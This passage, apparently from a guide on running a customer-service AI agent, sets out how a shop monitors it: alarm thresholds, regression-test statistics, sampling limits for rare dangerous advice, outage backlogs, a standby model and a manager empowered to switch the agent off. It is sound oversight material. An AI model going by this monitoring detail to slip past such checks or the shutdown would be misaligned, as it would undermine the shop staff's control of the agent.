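| Refund fraud | Daily refund total and an audit of 50 refunds a week | 300 refunds in a day instead of the usual 200, or a trick that works twice | Suspend automatic refunds |
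| Too many stored notes | Number of notes per customer, daily | Any customer above 30 | Remove notes and repair the clean-up software |
| Broken alarm or fallback | Planted failures every week and a switch-off exercise every three months | Staff or software miss a planted failure, or the exercise overruns | Repair it and repeat the check |

The agent normally fails about 1 percent of the fixed questions, because the shop chose ones it could answer reliably. With hourly runs, five failures out of 50 would occur by chance about once in nine months. If a faulty update makes 10 percent of the answers wrong, a single run has a 57 percent chance of triggering the alarm, and three runs have a 92 percent chance. A fault that affects 40 percent of the answers would almost certainly trigger it within the hour.

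The random sample is unlikely to catch very rare failures. If the agent gives dangerous product advice once in 200,000 conversations, a sample of 200 a day will include one about every 1,000 days. The shop therefore needs an easy way for customers to report problems. It also has the software block certain kinds of advice, such as how to repair electrical products.

If the shop has to switch the agent off completely, an automated menu can handle 6,000 of the 10,000 daily conversations, mostly by showing where a parcel is. The other 4,000 need a person, but the contact centre can take only 1,500, so each day without the agent leaves 2,500 customers waiting. When the agent returns, the centre has spare capacity for 700 a day, so clearing one day's backlog takes almost four days, and clearing a week's backlog would take 25 days.

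The shop therefore decides it can tolerate an outage of up to one day. For longer outages, it tests a second supplier's model on the same regression suite and keeps it ready, with automatic refunds disabled. It repeats that test every month because the second model can also change. The shop names a manager for each shift who can switch off the agent without further approval.

Grading takes ten hours of staff time a day, and the fixed questions add 1,200 agent replies. Nowlan and Heap recommend making cautious choices at first and revising them as operating data come in. After three months, if the supplier has announced every change in advance, the shop might run the fixed questions every two hours. It should be slower to halve the graded sample, because detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent would then require comparing two 38-day periods instead of two 19-day periods.
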